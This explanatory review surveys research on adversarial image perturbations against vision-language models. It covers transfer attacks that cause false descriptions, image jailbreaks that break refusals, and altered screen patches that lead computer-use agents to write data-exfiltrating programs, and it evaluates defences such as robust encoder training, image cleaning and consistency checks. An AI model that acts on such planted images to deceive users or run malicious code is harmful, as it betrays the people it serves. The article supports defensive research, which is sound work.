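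If anything, the larger budget favoured AttackVLM, though it also makes the alterations easier to see. When Xiaohan Zhao and colleagues asked people to pick out altered images, participants identified 42% of M-Attack-V2's images at a budget of 16 and 27% at a budget of 8. They wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the untouched photographs, respectively. At a budget of 8 and a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 44% to 51% of images with the three GPT-6 models and 98% with Grok 4.7.

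### Models that reason before answering

Many commercial models can now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This made little difference in these tests, though it might be expected to help the models catch the error.

Reasoning made little difference to attack success rates in these tests. Li and colleagues measured 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, against 95% on GPT-4o. On Claude 3.7, the rate went from 37% to 35% with reasoning turned on. Yuan and colleagues found similarly small changes at their stricter threshold, from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. More reasoning didn't protect GPT-5 either, as M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images at low, medium and high effort.

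Both groups suggest that the error arises in perception, before reasoning starts. Li and colleagues point out that a reasoning model and its ordinary counterpart probably share their vision components, and that the reasoning happens only in text. The model therefore reasons about a bird if the embeddings already describe one.

OpenAI's o3 is a partial test of this explanation, because it can also reason with images. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 on 98% of images. In some cases, o3 remarked on suspicious visual artefacts but still described the target in its final answer. This suggests that o3 can perceive at least some evidence of tampering, but in these cases it didn't use that evidence to reject the false content.

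The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it by inspecting the embeddings. The task also left little room for reasoning to help, because the researchers asked the models to describe a single image and gave them no other information that could contradict it. Yuan and colleagues leave question answering and longer conversations to future work. Reasoning might help more there, for example when a caption or an earlier message conflicts with the altered image.

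## What altered images mean for safety and which defences have been tested

Zhao and colleagues argued that a system is only about as robust as its most vulnerable type of input, so a language model that withstands hostile text may still fail once it accepts images. They thought images were easier to attack because a person may need to try many wordings to attack through text, whereas a program can alter an image automatically. They also warned that products built on open models could inherit this weakness.

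Zhao and colleagues' experiments showed that an altered image can make a model give a false description, and that the false content persisted over several turns in the conversations with MiniGPT-4. They also suggested that attackers might bypass safety or privacy checks, inject malicious code, or control robots and other devices without permission, but they did not test any of these attacks.

The evidence supports some of these suggestions better than others. A false description may be enough to get a violent picture past a moderation system that relies on a model's descriptions. Injecting code is harder because a command usually has to be exactly right, and the 2023 attack produced answers that only roughly matched the target.

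### False descriptions and broken refusals

Some altered images make a model describe a picture falsely, while image jailbreaks make it comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. An attacker who wants a false description is usually deceiving another user, so the alteration has to be hard to see. In a jailbreak, the attacker may be the user, in which case the alteration doesn't need to be hidden.

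The two kinds of image also transfer differently between models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models. Their images always broke the refusals of the model they were made for, but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Images made for eight models at once worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. By contrast, using several surrogates contributed greatly to M-Attack's success in making commercial models give false descriptions.

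Schaeffer and colleagues did find some transfer between nearly identical models. They tested models that started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, and had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and helpful the answers were. The jailbreak image raised the rating from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. Images made for eight close relatives of a model came near the maximum on most targets, but failed on a model with the same starting parts whose connecting layer had a separate first stage of training.

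Schaeffer and colleagues said they had not ruled out transferable jailbreaks. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed an explanation based on the fact that two models can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently internally. For example, one model might compute its output as $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. A second model might use the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two models agree on every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

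Now add a change δ directly to the internal representation. The effects on the two outputs are

$$\text{first model: } w \cdot \delta \qquad\qquad \text{second model: } w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

The same change generally affects the two models differently. If *Q* is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first model, δ is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second model is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times the size of its effect on the first, where *H* is the length of the representation. For a length of 4,096, that is just over 1%.

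Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on the language model much as δ does, because they reach it as embeddings through a connecting layer that differs from model to model. They compared image representations just after that layer and found that no two of the models they examined had similar ones. Hostile text, which enters every model as ordinary words, transferred between models much better than images did, with success rates of up to 100% on some models and 0% on others. They acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation.

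This account doesn't obviously explain why false descriptions transfer so well. One possibility is that every competent model has to convert a picture of a bird into something its language model can process as "bird". An image whose embedding resembles a bird's could then fool many models because they all share this conversion. Breaking a refusal may depend more on the quirks of one language model, but neither team tested this explanation.

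Later work weakens the negative result but doesn't overturn it. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a single image using one open model and tried it on five others. On SafeBench, a set of harmful requests, the models complied 71% of the time, against 41% without an attack. With two earlier attacks they complied 41% and 20% of the time, so those attacks gave no real gain, much as Schaeffer and colleagues would have predicted.

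On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, compliance rose from 6% to 52%. The image accounts for only part of this increase, because the attack also rewords the request. On four of the five models, rewording alone produced 25% compliance, and adding the image raised it to 58%.

The effect on commercial models was smaller. After Cui and colleagues removed the most harmful requests from the test, average compliance across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku was 32% with altered images, up from 20%. All three models are small and well behind current ones, so this is weak evidence about today's best systems.

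### Agents that act on what they see

An agent can act on a false description. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) wrote 200 adversarial tasks for agents that browse realistic shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user, such as a seller, who can change only their own listing. Some attacks are meant to mislead the agent about a product detail, such as its colour. Others are meant to make it add the product to the basket or leave a comment.

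The image attacks used a budget of 16 on one picture, which filled less than 5% of the page. The attacker's access made a large difference:

| What the attacker changed and knew | Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Image, with full access to the agent's open captioning model | GPT-4V | 67% |
| Image, with full access to the agent's open captioning model | GPT-4o | 31% |
| Image, with black-box access | GPT-4o, writing its own captions | 19% |
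| Image, with black-box access | GPT-4o, without captions | 10% |
| Text of the listing, with black-box access | GPT-4o | 40% |

The 67% in the paper's abstract comes from an older model with a captioning component that the attacker could fully inspect. The black-box attack, which Wu and colleagues built on several CLIP encoders, is closest to the 2023 threat model and succeeded much less often. They also started each agent on the page with the altered content and chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack. The rates therefore apply only to agents that have already reached the page, and a seller using the attack would succeed less often across all the agents browsing a site.

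GPT-4o was more vulnerable here to attack through text than through images. This is consistent with the idea that a system is only as robust as its weakest input, but not with the assumption that images are the weakest. Altered images still have an advantage for the attacker because they are harder to notice than a hostile instruction in a product description, which the site's owner can read.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, studied agents that operate a whole computer from screenshots. They altered one patch of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or part of the desktop background. When the agent took a screenshot, it wrote a malicious program, such as one that sent private data to the attacker, instead of continuing with the user's task. The patches also worked with user requests and screen layouts that Aichberger and colleagues hadn't used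 to make them.

This is close to the code injection that Zhao and colleagues had only suggested, but the attacker needed the weights of the agent's vision-language model. The result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same to a commercial agent. Developers who build agents on open models have more reason to worry, since an attacker can download the weights.

Screenshots also avoid much of the difficulty that the 2023 paper left to future work. The angle, lighting or blur in a robot's camera image could destroy a small perturbation. A screenshot copies the pixels exactly, although the agent may then shrink it.

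Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that attacks on vision-language models for driving caused trajectory deviations in 70% of physical trials, according to *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026). That attack used gradients through the whole model, so it assumed much more access than Zhao et al. (2023) did. Making a vehicle deviate is also easier than steering it along a chosen path.

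### Low success rates can come from weak attacks

Zini and colleagues' experiments show how hard it is to tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack was badly aimed. They had full access to the image encoders of four open models and used 1,000 random pairs of source and target images. Their perturbation budgets, converted to the 0-to-255 scale, ranged from about 13 to 51.

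| Model | Targeted, budget 13 | Targeted, budget 51 | Untargeted, budget 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

Phi-3.5 failed on 93% of the untargeted images, so it isn't safe to conclude from these figures that the model is "highly robust" to targeted attacks, as Zini and colleagues describe it.

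The results for Qwen give a more direct reason for doubt. Zini and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL shares its image encoder with the 72-billion-parameter version. Jia and colleagues attacked the larger version by transfer and succeeded on 82% of images with a budget of 16. Zini and colleagues did much worse on the smaller version, even with full access to the encoder. The two teams used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. The simpler attack used by Zini and colleagues was probably weak, and a stronger one might also raise the 2% for Phi-3.5.

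A defence can look good in tests because the attack was weak, or because the attacker didn't know about the defence and so didn't try to get around it.

### Training the encoder on altered images

The most direct defence is to make the image encoder harder to fool. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this by continuing CLIP's training on altered images. For each training photograph *x*, they searched within the budget for the altered version *z* whose embedding was furthest from the one that the original encoder gave the clean photograph:

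$$\max_{z} \left\| \phi(z) - \phi_{org}(x) \right\|^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training and $\phi_{org}$ is the original CLIP encoder. Training adjusts φ over many photographs to reduce the distance between its embedding of an altered photograph and $\phi_{org}$'s embedding of the clean version. The new encoder learns to give both versions nearly the same embedding. Because the target is always the original embedding, a developer can swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining anything else. The extra training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

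The table gives LLaVA-1.5's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests. The averages aren't percentages, because one of the captioning scores can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Unaltered images | Attack with budget 2 | Attack with budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Trained with budget 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Trained with budget 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

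Here the attacker did know about the defence, because Schlarmann and colleagues ran gradient attacks on the protected models. That makes the gain from 1.0 to 26.3 fairly convincing. But the protected model still lost more than half of its score under attack, and the defence lowered its score on unaltered images by 11 points. That drop was proportionally largest on questions about text in images, where the score fell from 37.1 to 27.6, which would be a drawback for an agent that reads screens.

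Those attacks were untargeted. Schlarmann and colleagues found that the encoder trained with a budget of 4 was fully robust to targeted attacks at that budget, and they write in their abstract that stealthy attacks with manipulated images "are no longer possible". That claim is too broad, because the 2023 paper used a budget of 8 and most of the later transfer attacks used 16. An encoder that resists attacks at 4 may still fail against these.

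*Robust CLIP* improved on an earlier method, TeCoA, which trained the encoder to put altered photographs into the right ImageNet categories. With TeCoA at the same training budget of 4, LLaVA scored 55.2 on unaltered images and 24.0 under attack, both lower than with *Robust CLIP*. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) again uses text to guide training, aiming to make CLIP more robust on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Because it focuses on CLIP itself, it is less direct evidence about models that answer in sentences.

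### Cleaning the image before use

A company can also process every uploaded image to try to destroy the perturbation. This takes little compute and leaves the model unchanged. Zhao and colleagues' random-noise test had already suggested this could work, since adding enough noise restored the correct description.

Jia and colleagues tried six such defences on six commercial models, with 100 image pairs per model. JPEG compression discards fine detail. Reducing the bit depth to 4 leaves 16 possible levels for each colour value instead of 256. A median filter replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, and total-variation minimisation produces a smoother image close to the original. ComDefend and DISCO are neural networks trained to reconstruct a clean image. The table gives average success rates at the 0.5 threshold.

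| Defence | Jia and colleagues' attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 63.8% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% | 55.7% |
| 4-bit colour | 77.8% | 50.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation | 73.7% | 49.5% |
| ComDefend | 61.8% | 37.0% |
| Median filter | 60.5% | 34.3% |
| DISCO | 58.7% | 29.7% |

Even with the best defence, the stronger attack still worked on more than half of the images. JPEG compression, which many websites already apply, barely helped. Reducing images to 4-bit colour was also a weak defence, because a value near the boundary between two of the 16 levels needs only a small change to round to the other one. The levels are about 17 apart, so rounding can enlarge that small change to about 17, although the attacks themselves could change a value by at most 16.

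Jia and colleagues appear not to have adapted their attack to the defences. An attacker who knew which cleaning step a company used could account for it, so these figures probably overstate how well the defences work. However, the 85.5% figure without defences comes from the smaller test and is probably inflated, as the average for the same six models was 75.0% on 1,000 pairs.

The comparison measures only attack success, not how much cleaning harms answers about ordinary pictures. A median filter probably does little damage to a photograph of a dog, but it could make small print unreadable.

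### Detecting altered images and suspicious queries

A system can also check whether an image has been altered instead of trying to repair it. Wu and colleagues tested a consistency check on the GPT-4o agent whose open captioning model they had attacked. GPT-4o captioned each picture on the page separately, and its caption replaced the existing one if the two disagreed. This cut the attack's success rate from 31% to nearly zero. The check was expensive, because 70% of the pages had more than ten images and each image needed its own call to the model.

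The attacker in that test targeted only the open captioning model. An attacker who knew about the check would also target GPT-4o's captions, and the black-box attack had already corrupted 38% of those. Wu and colleagues therefore put the upper limit on success against the check at 38%, higher than the 31% with no defence. They didn't run the combined attack, so the real figure could be much lower.

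They found a similar pattern when a second component reviewed the agent's work and could send it back for another attempt. If the attacker couldn't influence the reviewer, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. If the altered image also misled the reviewer, the rate rose to 36%. Simpler measures did little. Telling the model to distrust inconsistent content did not help, and paraphrasing the untrusted text lowered the success rate only to 27.5%.

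Detecting the perturbation itself is still difficult. Aichberger and colleagues call this a general problem and contrast it with hostile text, which filters are getting better at catching. Schaeffer and colleagues list detecting image jailbreaks as a direction for future research.

Repeated queries should be easier to notice. The second stage of the 2023 attack sends the victim model about 800 nearly identical images with the same question, which is unusual for a customer. A company could look for such clusters and block the account, although an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. This monitoring can't stop a pure transfer attack, because the company may see the finished image only once.
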